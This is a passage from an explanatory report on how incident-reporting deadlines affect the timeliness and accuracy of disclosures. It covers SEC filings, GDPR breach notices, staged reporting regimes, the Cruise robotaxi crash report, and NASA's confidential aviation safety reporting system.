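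These results need some caution because Congress had recently required new checks on companies' internal controls, which gave auditors more to do just as they had less time to do it. *Unexpected Consequences* finds that companies whose own deadline had not changed waited longer for their audits if their auditors had many clients on the faster timetable. Incident deadlines could have a similar effect, since firms in many industries hire the same forensic consultants. If a deadline makes large firms call them in sooner, smaller firms could be left waiting.

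Companies mostly still filed on time under the shorter deadline. Impink et al. found that they met their 10-K deadlines more often than earlier research had reported, and that investors reacted badly to unexplained delays. When a company gave no meaningful reason for filing late, its shares fell by 1.44%. Together with the drug and device reports, this suggests a rough pattern in which a firm that runs out of time sacrifices either punctuality or quality, depending on which costs it less. Late accounts cost a company money immediately, so it files on time, with errors in the document. Late drug reports have cost companies very little, so some of them file late.

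The direction of the effect probably carries over to incident reports, as does the finding that smaller organisations suffer more, but the size of the effect probably does not. An accountant with 75 days instead of 90 has the same records and less time to check them, whereas an engineer 72 hours after a break-in does not yet have the records and may not know which ones exist. Restating accounts is also embarrassing for a company, but an agency expects the first estimate of a breach to change.

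A closer parallel is Form 8-K, which American companies use to announce important events as they happen. In 2004 the SEC cut its deadline to four business days. The earlier limit ranged from five business days to 15 calendar days, depending on the event, according to FindLaw's *The Time for Preparing for Increased Reporting on Form 8-K is Now*. In *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness*, a paper accepted by *The Accounting Review*, Jessie Watkins compared the change in filings that the new deadline had likely hurried with the change in filings that companies would have made within four business days anyway.

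The hurried filings were shorter and contained fewer numbers. Investors disagreed more about what the filings meant, and the gap between well-informed investors and others widened. Watkins attributes both effects to the missing content. Investors got the news sooner, but it was less useful, at least on the day it came out.

Besides shortening the deadline, the 2004 rule nearly doubled the number of events that companies had to report and gave them a limited safe harbor for failing to file on some of them, as FindLaw explains. Watkins's comparison of hurried and unhurried filings largely controls for these other changes, because both groups were subject to the new rule. It does not show whether investors were worse off overall, because they received a less detailed report several days earlier, and a study of the filing date cannot measure how much the earlier report was worth to them.

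Rushed accounts contained more errors, while rushed event notices left more out. Omissions are much easier for an agency to deal with, because an official who sees a blank knows to ask about it. Requiring a figure in every box would push firms from omissions towards errors, which is why the treatment of placeholder numbers matters so much.

### Four business days for cyberattacks

The SEC (2023) added cyberattacks to the list of events that companies must announce on Form 8-K. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the business. If it does not yet know some of this, it must say so and amend the filing later. The US attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

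VF Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, filed on 18 December 2023, the day the rule took effect and five days after it detected an attack. It reported that the attack had materially disrupted its operations and that the intruders had stolen personal data, but it had not yet determined the financial effect. A month later it amended the filing to estimate that the intruders had taken the data of 35.5 million customers. In January 2024, a week after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft announced that Russian state hackers had been reading some of its corporate email. It reported no material effect on its operations and had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. In March it amended the filing to report that the hackers had used what they stole to reach some of its source code.

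Neither first filing was false, but each left out the fact that turned out to matter most. The pattern has continued with River Financial Corp, which filed under the rule on 25 June 2026 and then amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells access to SEC filings. An investor who read only the first version of any of these filings would have known that an incident had happened but little about how bad it was.

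Microsoft's filing also shows why the rule is hard to judge by its filings. Microsoft filed even though a company has no duty to do so if it has not found an incident material. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* describes how Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained the SEC's 2024 request that companies use the mandatory heading only for material incidents. A company that is sure an incident is material but cannot yet measure the damage should still use that heading.

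The voluntary heading, Item 8.01, has no deadline. Upbound Group used it in 2026 for incidents it considered not material on the current facts, and promised to reassess them if the facts changed. Almost two-thirds of the companies that Greenberg Traurig counted took the voluntary route, so the four-day limit did not directly determine when they filed. It may still have hurried them, because a company that expects to find an incident material soon has a reason to file something now.

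Greenberg Traurig also found that recent filings describe the affected systems and stolen data in more detail than earlier ones did, especially under the mandatory heading. Companies may have learned to write better notices under the same deadline. But the average mandatory filing could also have improved because companies now report most unclear cases under the voluntary heading, so the remaining mandatory filings come from companies that already know a good deal about their incidents.

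Attackers have also used the deadline to put pressure on victims. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not announced the attack within four days. Extortionists would gain much less leverage from a confidential reporting deadline than they do from a public one.

The rule's future is uncertain. The two Republican commissioners who opposed it in 2023 were in the minority, but the Commission has since gained a Republican-appointed majority under a new chair, Paul Atkins (LexBlog). On 10 April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to abolish the cyber filing requirement, or to narrow it and add explicit safe harbors, according to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026). The letter, published by one of the five,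 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, asks for the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States (SIFMA, 2026). Companies were still complying with the rule that summer, as River Financial's filing indicates. If the SEC abolishes the rule, researchers will be able to see which incidents companies still disclose voluntarily.

### Too many reports in 72 hours

European regulators have complained more about unnecessary reports than about late or thin ones. James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the ICO, told a business conference in September 2018 that the ICO's breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of the calls, the organisation decided after talking to an official that its breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Some firms were reporting to be transparent or to protect themselves, and others believed they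 had to report everything. Dipple-Johnstone also said some reports were incomplete.

At the end of the rule's first year, the ICO reported that it had closed about 12,000 breach cases. More than 82% required no further action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. These figures fit the theory of crying wolf, but they do not prove that firms over-reported on that scale. A firm can properly report a breach it has already dealt with, and the ICO can learn from many such reports that criminals are exploiting the same weakness. The fact that a third of callers had breaches that did not qualify is better evidence of over-reporting, but it comes from the rule's first few months, when firms understood it least.

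It is also unclear how much of the excess reporting the 72-hour deadline caused. A firm with little time to investigate will report events that a longer investigation would have ruled out. But the GDPR's trigger for reporting also leads to more reports, because a firm must notify unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, so a firm that is unsure has to report. If the hotel group in the earlier example had sent one guest's bill to another guest by mistake, it would understand the event within ten minutes. It might still file because it could not be confident that there was no risk, and another day would not change that.

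The two halves of the European Commission's proposal should therefore have quite different effects. Raising the threshold to breaches "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025) would keep breaches like the misdirected hotel bill out of the authority's files. Extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours would remove only those events that firms can rule out on the fourth day. The lawyer quoted by White & Case expects the extra day to make little difference, and the studies of accounts and Form 8-K, which concern changes of days or weeks, do not contradict that.

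The member states' draft from June 2026 would do more to reduce firms' doubt about whether to report a breach than to ease the time pressure on them. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, would publish a common template for notifications and two lists. One would describe when a breach is likely to create a high risk, and the other when it is not. The second list matters more for over-reporting, because a firm that finds its own case there can stop worrying that it needs to report. Firms would still have to assess and record every breach.

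The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position in October, favoring national entry points for incident reports over the single European one the Commission wanted, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, but two of its committees had produced a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

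### Changing the deadline and nothing else

American state laws seem like the obvious place to isolate the effect of a deadline. Many originally required firms to notify breach victims "without unreasonable delay", and some states have since set a limit in days. Colorado adopted a 30-day limit in 2018, Washington cut its limit from 45 days to 30 in 2020, New York introduced a 30-day limit in December 2024, and California's took effect in January 2026. Some state attorneys general publish the notices they receive, and Maine's lists when each breach happened, when the firm discovered it and when it told its customers. A researcher could compare the gaps between those dates before and after each change, using the states that kept the vaguer wording as a comparison.

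Little published research tests how the length of a deadline affects reports. In the best-known study of state breach laws, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that having a law cuts identity thefts resulting from breaches by about 6%, but this estimate doesn't show whether the number of days matters. Since national firms may follow the strictest state's limit everywhere, a study of deadlines would work best with small firms whose customers are all in one state.

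The changes that researchers have been able to study, or soon might, all came with something else.

| Change | Deadline | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| US annual reports, early 2000s | 90 days to 75, then 60 for the largest companies | New checks on internal controls |
| US event notices (Form 8-K), 2004 | Between five business and 15 calendar days, to four business days | Almost twice as many reportable events, and a limited safe harbor |
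| UK data breaches, 2018 | None for most firms, to 72 hours | A new duty to report and much larger fines |
| US material cyberattacks, 2023 | No fixed limit, to four business days | A new duty to announce them |
| EU data breaches, proposed | 72 hours to 96 | A higher threshold and a common template |

Accounting has the strongest evidence because at least five teams have studied the same change, a shorter deadline for annual reports. One of these studies is *Regulating the timing of disclosure* (Bryant-Kutcher, Peng and Weber, 2013). The teams had data on thousands of companies that filed the same form every year, and they could check those filings against later corrections. Studies of incident reports rarely have either advantage.

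The European proposal could supply something similar if the authorities prepare for it. The higher threshold will distort the total number of notifications, but firms must report breaches likely to create a high risk under both versions of the law. An authority could compare only these breaches before and after the change, looking at how soon firms reported them, how much the first notice contained and how often firms had to correct it. Because firms must record every breach, inspectors could also sample those records and count the high-risk breaches that firms never reported.

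## How do reporting systems handle facts that are not yet known?

Firms leave things out when they have to report quickly, as they did when the SEC shortened the Form 8-K deadline. Many incident laws allow for this through staged reporting, in which a firm sends a short early notice and then one or more fuller reports by later deadlines. The agency gets early warning but accepts that it will be incomplete and partly wrong. Whether this works depends on what the first notice must contain and what happens when it is wrong.

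### What each stage contains

Operators of American nuclear plants first report an incident by telephone, within one, four or eight hours depending on the event, and state the type of emergency or event. According to NRC guidance, the regulator needs the call this early because it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. Neither purpose requires knowing the cause, which the operator can give later in a written report due 60 days after discovery. That report describes the event, its safety consequences, the cause of each failure if the operator knows it, and the planned remedy.

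Between the two, the operator must keep the NRC informed of changes. In a serious emergency, the rule in eCFR also requires it to switch on a computer link within an hour of declaring the emergency. The link sends plant data directly to the NRC, without anyone choosing what to report.

The NRC has tended to lengthen these deadlines. Until a rule change in 2000, the written report was due in 30 days. NRC (2003) describes a staff recommendation to make a similar change for stored nuclear fuel, from four hours to eight for the initial notice and from 30 days to 60 for the written report. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notices of events that are not emergencies. The NRC agreed to consider this, according to its *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), and its staff later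 drafted an analysis of a proposed rule. The notices were still required in July 2026.

Pipeline operators in the United States must call a federal hotline within one hour of "confirmed discovery", the point at which they can reasonably tell, even from a preliminary look, that a reportable event has happened. The call includes an estimate of how much has leaked. Within 48 hours they must contact the hotline again to revise or confirm the estimate, even if they have learned nothing new. They must also file a written report within 30 days of discovery.

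The EU's network security law, NIS2, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires firms to report incidents in stages, roughly in the order they learn the facts. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a firm must send an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours, it must add a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report, with the likely root cause, is due one month after the 72-hour notification. If the incident is still ongoing, the firm sends a progress report instead.

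Banks, insurers and other EU financial firms report under their own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must give notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after that notice, and a final report a month after the intermediate one. A firm without exact data must estimate, and the form has a field for whether a figure is actual or estimated. A firm that takes longer than a day to classify an incident still gets four hours from the classification, so DORA only partly removes the incentive to delay classifying an incident as major.

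EU data protection law lets firms file in phases too, but sets no dates for the later phases.

| System | First notice | Next stage | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | One, four or eight hours | Updates for as long as the event lasts | 60 days after discovery |
| US pipelines | One hour after confirmed discovery | 48 hours after confirmed discovery | 30 days after discovery |
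| EU network security law | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour notification |
| EU financial firms | Four hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the intermediate report |
| EU data protection law | 72 hours after awareness | In phases, "without undue further delay" | No fixed date |

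### When the first notice is wrong

An early notice can be wrong about whether the event was reportable. Suppose a reactor operator finds an emergency cooling pump outside its limits and calls the NRC within eight hours. Three weeks later, its engineers calculate that the pump would still have done its job. The operator can then retract the notice by calling the NRC again and explaining its reasoning. The NRC's guidance sets no time limit for retractions. The agency posts the retraction publicly alongside the original notice, so outsiders can check the explanation.

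Short deadlines make some retractions inevitable. If an agency treated retractions as errors, operators would learn to wait for engineers' analysis before reporting. European data protection authorities take the same view as the NRC, and under their joint guidelines firms face no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. DORA also lets financial firms reclassify an incident that never met the reporting threshold.

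Even when an event is reportable, the first figures can be wrong. In September 2013 a Tesoro pipeline leaked oil into a North Dakota wheat field. The first estimate was 750 barrels, and the final one was 20,600. The first estimate for Colonial Pipeline's August 2020 leak at Huntersville, North Carolina, was 63,000 gallons of gasoline. The company raised the figure to 273,000 within weeks, to 1.2 million early the next year and to about 2 million in 2022.

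Journalists remember the Tesoro and Colonial spills because the corrections were so large, so these cases can't show how far off a typical estimate is. Enbridge's first estimate for its 2010 spill near Marshall, Michigan, was 819,000 gallons, larger than the first estimate for either of those spills and within about 3% of the 843,000 gallons that federal investigators later gave. The Tesoro and Colonial pipelines had leaked underground for some time before passers-by noticed. Early figures for a slow leak tend to count what people have found so far, and that total can only rise.

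American health data law produces the largest corrections. Firms must tell the government within 60 days about breaches affecting 500 people or more, and must also tell local media if a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. A hospital that knows its breach is that large but has not finished counting often enters 500 or 501 and corrects the number later. Ascension, a hospital chain, filed 500 in July 2024 and changed it to about 5.6 million in December. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, also filed 500 that July, then raised the number to 100 million in October and finally to about 193 million, more than half the US population.

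Change Healthcare reported that its breach affected 500 people, although its parent's chief executive had told Congress in May that the attack might have exposed the data of a third of Americans. The form had a field for a number, and the company entered the smallest one that satisfied the rule. For three months, the official record understated the total by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The Department of Health and Human Services understood that 500 was a placeholder, but anyone using its database to study breaches has to guess which of the many entries of 500 and 501 are real counts.

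### Announcing the maximum

Facebook's first estimate, by contrast, was too high. On 28 September 2018, three days after discovering that attackers had stolen the digital keys that keep users logged in, it announced that the theft affected almost 50 million accounts. Two weeks later it cut the figure to 30 million. But the attackers had also taken more intimate information than the company first thought, including recent searches and locations for some users.

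*The Effects of GDPR's 72-Hour Notification Rule* (Schneier, 2018) recounts criticism of the EU's 72-hour deadline by Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief until that summer. Stamos blamed the deadline for a pattern in which a company announces the largest number of users who might be affected, rumours spread, and the truth comes out a month later in an official filing. He also argued that quick announcements prevent companies from working quietly with the police to catch the attackers.

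The argument treats two separate duties as one. Firms have 72 hours to send the authority a confidential notice, but they must tell users without undue delay only when the risk to those users is high. Stamos replied that, in his experience, what firms tell European authorities does not stay confidential. If that is common, a firm has to write even its confidential notice as though the public will read it. The stolen keys also gave attackers access to people's accounts, so Facebook had good reason to alert users before it had finished counting the affected accounts.

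It was reasonable for Facebook to announce a maximum in these circumstances. The announcement alarmed about 20 million people who turned out to be safe, but a minimum would have falsely reassured 30 million who were not. However, a maximum reported alone can be mistaken for an estimate. Maximums also become uninformative if firms report them too often, since a firm can always announce that every user may be affected.

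In December 2024, the Irish data protection authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent, €251 million over the breach. Most of the fine was for weaknesses in the design of the service. Of the rest, €8 million was for leaving out information that the company could and should have included in its notification, and €3 million was for poor records of the breach. No part of the fine was for the overestimate.

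### The robotaxi that moved again

The Irish decision depended on the difference between what a firm could not yet know and what it left out. A crash in San Francisco shows this difference more clearly.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

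Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, within one day and send an update on the tenth day. Neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services in the state. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Their timeline shows who knew about the dragging when Cruise reported to NHTSA.

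| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 2:23 a.m. | Photographs from the scene, some showing a trail of blood, are in Cruise's incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | The director of systems integrity posts in a channel with 77 staff that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discusses the dragging |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders, including the chief executive |
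| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the company's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | On a video call with NHTSA, Cruise's footage cuts out before the car moves again, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files the one-day report without the dragging |
| 10 or 11 October | Cruise files the ten-day report, which states that there are no updates |
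| 3 November | Cruise files a further report that describes the dragging |

(Quinn Emanuel dates the ten-day report to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October.)

The paralegal who drafted the one-day report did not know about the dragging, but others who handled the draft did. Company policy required the deputy general counsel to approve the report. According to notes from a meeting that morning, she considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a line about the car being undamaged, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

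Some staff told the investigators they thought the report had to cover only the collision. That reading is hard to defend, because the form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The ten-day report omitted the dragging because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition, but the paralegal took the answer to cover the whole incident and filed the report without asking a lawyer. By then *Forbes* had published an article about the dragging.

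On 3 October, Cruise did not know how badly the woman was hurt, and its engineers were still working out why the car had moved. But it had known for almost 11 hours that the car had moved with her underneath, and it left this out. It could have said in one sentence that, after stopping, the car travelled about 20 feet with the pedestrian beneath it and that the company was investigating why.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" mentality and a belief that the video would make the facts clear without explanation. That account has some support, since a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send NHTSA the footage an hour before filing. Cruise staff said a NHTSA official later told them that the agency learned of the dragging from the video.

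But the investigators worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that their report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately, hours after its leaders knew otherwise. In November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what each employee intended, but it is stronger evidence than a finding by the company's own lawyers.

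### What the omission cost

Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal case, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, had already required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and amended four that, like the October reports, were missing details. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

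The CPUC's penalty was smaller. One of its officials requested information on 5 October and received the video on 19 October. The official declared under penalty of perjury, in a CPUC filing, that Cruise had never offered the footage before then, but Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see it. Cruise proposed to pay $75,000. The CPUC asked in a ruling why the figure should not be $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it lacked the full facts. Cruise eventually paid the higher amount, the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024).

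The three payments total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told agencies, or failed to tell them, after a collision that the police blamed mainly on the Nissan's driver. The other consequences were far worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Chapman reported in *NHTSA* (2024), an Associated Press story. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The omission doesn't fully explain these consequences, because the state also considered the cars unsafe, and the dragging would have alarmed it even if Cruise had reported it fully.

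### From one day to five

NHTSA has since relaxed the rule that Cruise broke. Since 16 June 2025, its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has given companies five calendar days instead of one to report a serious crash involving an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance. Serious crashes include any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, crashes that cause only property damage go into a monthly report. NHTSA sought renewed approval for the order in 2026 with these deadlines unchanged.

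The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. A company that lacks some of the required information must file what it has, state why the rest is missing and update the report later. If it discovers an error, it should contact NHTSA as soon as possible. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

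A five-day deadline helps companies that are still gathering facts, but it would not have fixed the Cruise report. More than 100 people at the company knew by early morning on the first day that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the report filed more than a week later still left this out. The extra days also delay the warning when a fault affects a whole fleet. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash.

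The 2025 order also dropped the compulsory ten-day report. Companies now have to update a report only when they learn something materially new or different, by the fifteenth of the following month. This avoids many empty updates, but it relies on the company noticing that something has changed. The old rule required Cruise to look again on day ten and put its answer in writing. Cruise did this poorly, but its written answer of "no updates" gave NHTSA and prosecutors a second false statement to cite.

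The pipeline rule also requires operators to confirm their first figure in a call within 48 hours. This is easier to enforce than a duty to correct the figure, because an operator that doesn't call has visibly broken the rule.

### Making uncertainty visible

These cases suggest that firms handle missing facts better when the form lets them record what they don't know. On such a form, Change Healthcare could have marked the number of people affected as unknown and added that it might be as high as a third of the population. A blank field with a reason and an expected date for the figure is more useful than a placeholder of 500, which someone might later add to a total by mistake.

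A firm that marks a fact as unknown should also be committing itself to the claim that it doesn't know. Cruise's form had a single narrative box, so staff could argue afterwards about how much of the crash it was meant to cover. A separate question, "Did the vehicle move after the impact?", answered yes, no or unknown, would have left much less room for that argument. Answering "unknown" would have been plainly false, because Cruise knew the vehicle had moved. The paralegal would probably have had to ask an engineer, which might have been enough to get the fact into the report.

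When a quantity is uncertain, a range is more informative than a minimum or a maximum alone. The hotel group from the earlier example filed an estimate of 8,000 guests, and the true number was 31,000. If the booking system held the records of 60,000 guests, the group could have reported at least 8,000 confirmed and at most 60,000 possible, with a date for the next count. The HDPA would have learned that the problem might be much larger than 8,000, and the group would not have had to defend a wrong number. The upper figure needs as much care as the lower one because it can also be too low. Even a third of Americans, about 110 million people, was far below Change Healthcare's final count.

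Firms will use these options only if they face little penalty for good-faith errors and a substantial one for leaving them uncorrected. Letting firms retract reports reduces the risk of reporting in good faith. A penalty that grows daily, like the CPUC's, gives a firm a reason to correct its report today instead of next week, although $7,500 a day is a trivial sum for a company owned by GM. The penalty should run from when someone in the firm knew the missing fact. If it ran only from when the person filling in the form knew, a firm could protect itself by giving the job to someone who had not been told.

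## Do people report more to an agency that cannot punish them?

When Cruise reported its crash to an agency that could fine it, it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. One possible remedy is to have people report to an agency that cannot fine them, as American aviation has done since 1976.

The programme grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *ASRS*, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

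### A waiver that few people trusted

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for flying, licenses pilots and punishes violations. In April 1975 it opened a reporting programme, described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), that let anyone report a hazard, a near miss or their own mistake. If someone reported a violation within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reporters could tick a box to ask the FAA to keep their names confidential, as far as the law allowed.

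The FAA received fewer than 1,500 reports in 11 months, and many were of little use. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Activities in the Agency's 50th Year* attributes this to people's fear that the agency might punish them anyway.

People also distrusted the FAA for reasons other than punishment. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports that pilots and others who had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near collisions came to believe that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme. The FAA also ran air traffic control, so it was responsible for many of the hazards people might report, and it employed the controllers who were supposed to report them.

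### What NASA does with a name

In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let NASA receive the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but has no power over pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) explains how NASA would protect reporters. The form had a tear-off strip for the reporter's name, address and telephone number. NASA staff first checked whether the report concerned a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard, and called the reporter if they needed to know more. They then tore off the strip, stamped it and mailed it back as proof of filing, normally within 24 to 48 hours. They also deleted anything in the report that might identify the people involved.

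The FAA still needed a way to find out who had earned a waiver, so NASA kept a note of each incident's date, time, place and type, without names, for 45 days. An FAA official investigating a violation could ask whether anyone had reported it, and if someone had, the FAA dropped the case. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 169 such requests in the first three months. NASA had a matching report for 16 of them.

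The programme did not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sent reports of them to investigators with the names attached, as it did with 12 accident reports in those three months. If a pilot had flown recklessly, the FAA could not use the report, but it could punish the pilot using evidence it found elsewhere.

NASA still receives the reports under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and reporters still have two protections. The first is a use restriction. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except in cases of accident or crime. The second is a safe harbor, which has been narrower since 1979. The FAA may now record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and the reporter can prove that they filed within ten days. NASA notes that people the FAA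 has found guilty of another violation in the past five years do not qualify. The waiver covers only the person who files, so a captain can no longer rely on the co-pilot's report.

### From 1,500 reports to 2.3 million

NASA received 1,464 reports in its first three months, about as many as the FAA had received in 11. NASA averaged 488 a month, at least three and a half times the FAA's average of at most 136. The FAA's own account described the increase as "more than double", while a witness at a 1979 congressional hearing put it at about tenfold. The tenfold figure is probably too high, because it would mean the FAA had received only about 540 reports in total, and that total was described as "fewer than 1,500".

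More than 99% of NASA's first reporters gave their names. They were willing to identify themselves to a government agency as long as it was NASA. The FAA also judged the reports to be much better than those it had received itself.

By 1997 people were filing about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) put the total at over 2.3 million reports and the usual number at more than 10,000 a month, although only 8,846 arrived in February 2026.

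The later growth is weaker evidence about whether the recipient matters than the jump in 1976. NASA now receives some reports through programmes run for airline staff and controllers, as a processing diagram in NASA (2017) shows. People who file through these programmes have already agreed to tell others besides NASA. Pilots have also had decades to get used to the form.

### Distrust or fear of punishment?

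People may hold back reports because they fear a penalty or because they distrust the agency promising not to impose one. The 1976 change separates these explanations. The FAA offered a penalty waiver in 1975, but few people took it up. Far more people reported after NASA began receiving the reports in 1976, although the waiver was much the same. So a waiver was not enough when the agency offering it also collected the evidence.

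But other things changed along with the recipient. The 1976 terms gave reports of reckless flying some protection. NASA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of its database, and the organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme then urged their members to take part. The programme was also a year older and better known. A single before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

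The people who ran the programme disagreed about this too. John Winant, who chaired its advisory committee, told the FAA in 1979 that immunity from penalties was the most important incentive to report. Reynard argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a system might succeed without a penalty waiver but that a ban on using the reports as evidence was essential. Both had an interest in their answer. Winant was president of an association of business aircraft operators, whose pilots benefited from the waiver, and Reynard directed the NASA programme, which had no control over penalties.

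Having people report to a trusted recipient without any waiver of penalties would settle the question. The FAA proposed this in 1979, but narrowed the waiver instead after pilots, controllers and Congress objected.

NASA's inability to punish pilots probably matters less than the fact that it does not keep their names. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots to trust it to ignore information in its own files. Under the NASA system, no official has the pilot's name once NASA has mailed back the identification strip, so the pilot's protection no longer depends on the goodwill of future officials. An agency that could not punish anyone but forwarded signed reports to the FAA would probably have received few more reports than the FAA did.

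The programme also depends on the FAA continuing to punish people. A waiver helps a pilot only if the FAA might otherwise learn of the violation, by radar or from another witness. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained that one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond saw this as abuse, but the reporting model also predicts it when pilots who stay silent lose the chance of a reduced penalty. If the FAA had stopped enforcing its rules, some pilots would still have reported out of concern for safety, but the rest would have had much less reason to.

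### Good for causes, bad for rates

Confidential reports are most useful for explaining why something went wrong. Radar can show that an aircraft left its assigned altitude, but the pilot can explain that two instructions sounded alike. More than 70% of the reports describe human error, often the reporter's own, according to Reynard. Reporters sign the form, so NASA's analysts can question them before destroying the link to their names. In 1979 the analysts sought more details on about 16% of reports and reached about 70% of those reporters.

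The reports also reveal patterns that one person cannot see. Eisenbraun recounts how a pilot flying into Las Vegas on a moonless night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems NASA identified. The early figures don't support this. Of the first 108 NASA warnings to receive a reply, 70 concerned problems that the FAA or others had fixed or intended to fix, and in only 19 of those cases was the work already under way when the warning arrived. (The figures come from NASA's own managers, who had an interest in showing that the programme was useful.)

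The standard criticism is that such reports cannot show how often anything happens. Suppose pilots send 300 reports about altitude mistakes near one airport and 30 about another. The first airport may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times the traffic. Its controllers may also notice more of the mistakes, which gives pilots more reason to file for the waiver. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports.

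Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's reporting programme for staff of charter airlines and similar operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, while the number involving violations fell from six to none, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. The operators may have become safer, or summer may be quieter than winter. The foundation cautioned that staff might simply have been reporting less, and AIN thought this was more likely because the number of reports to NASA had stayed high.

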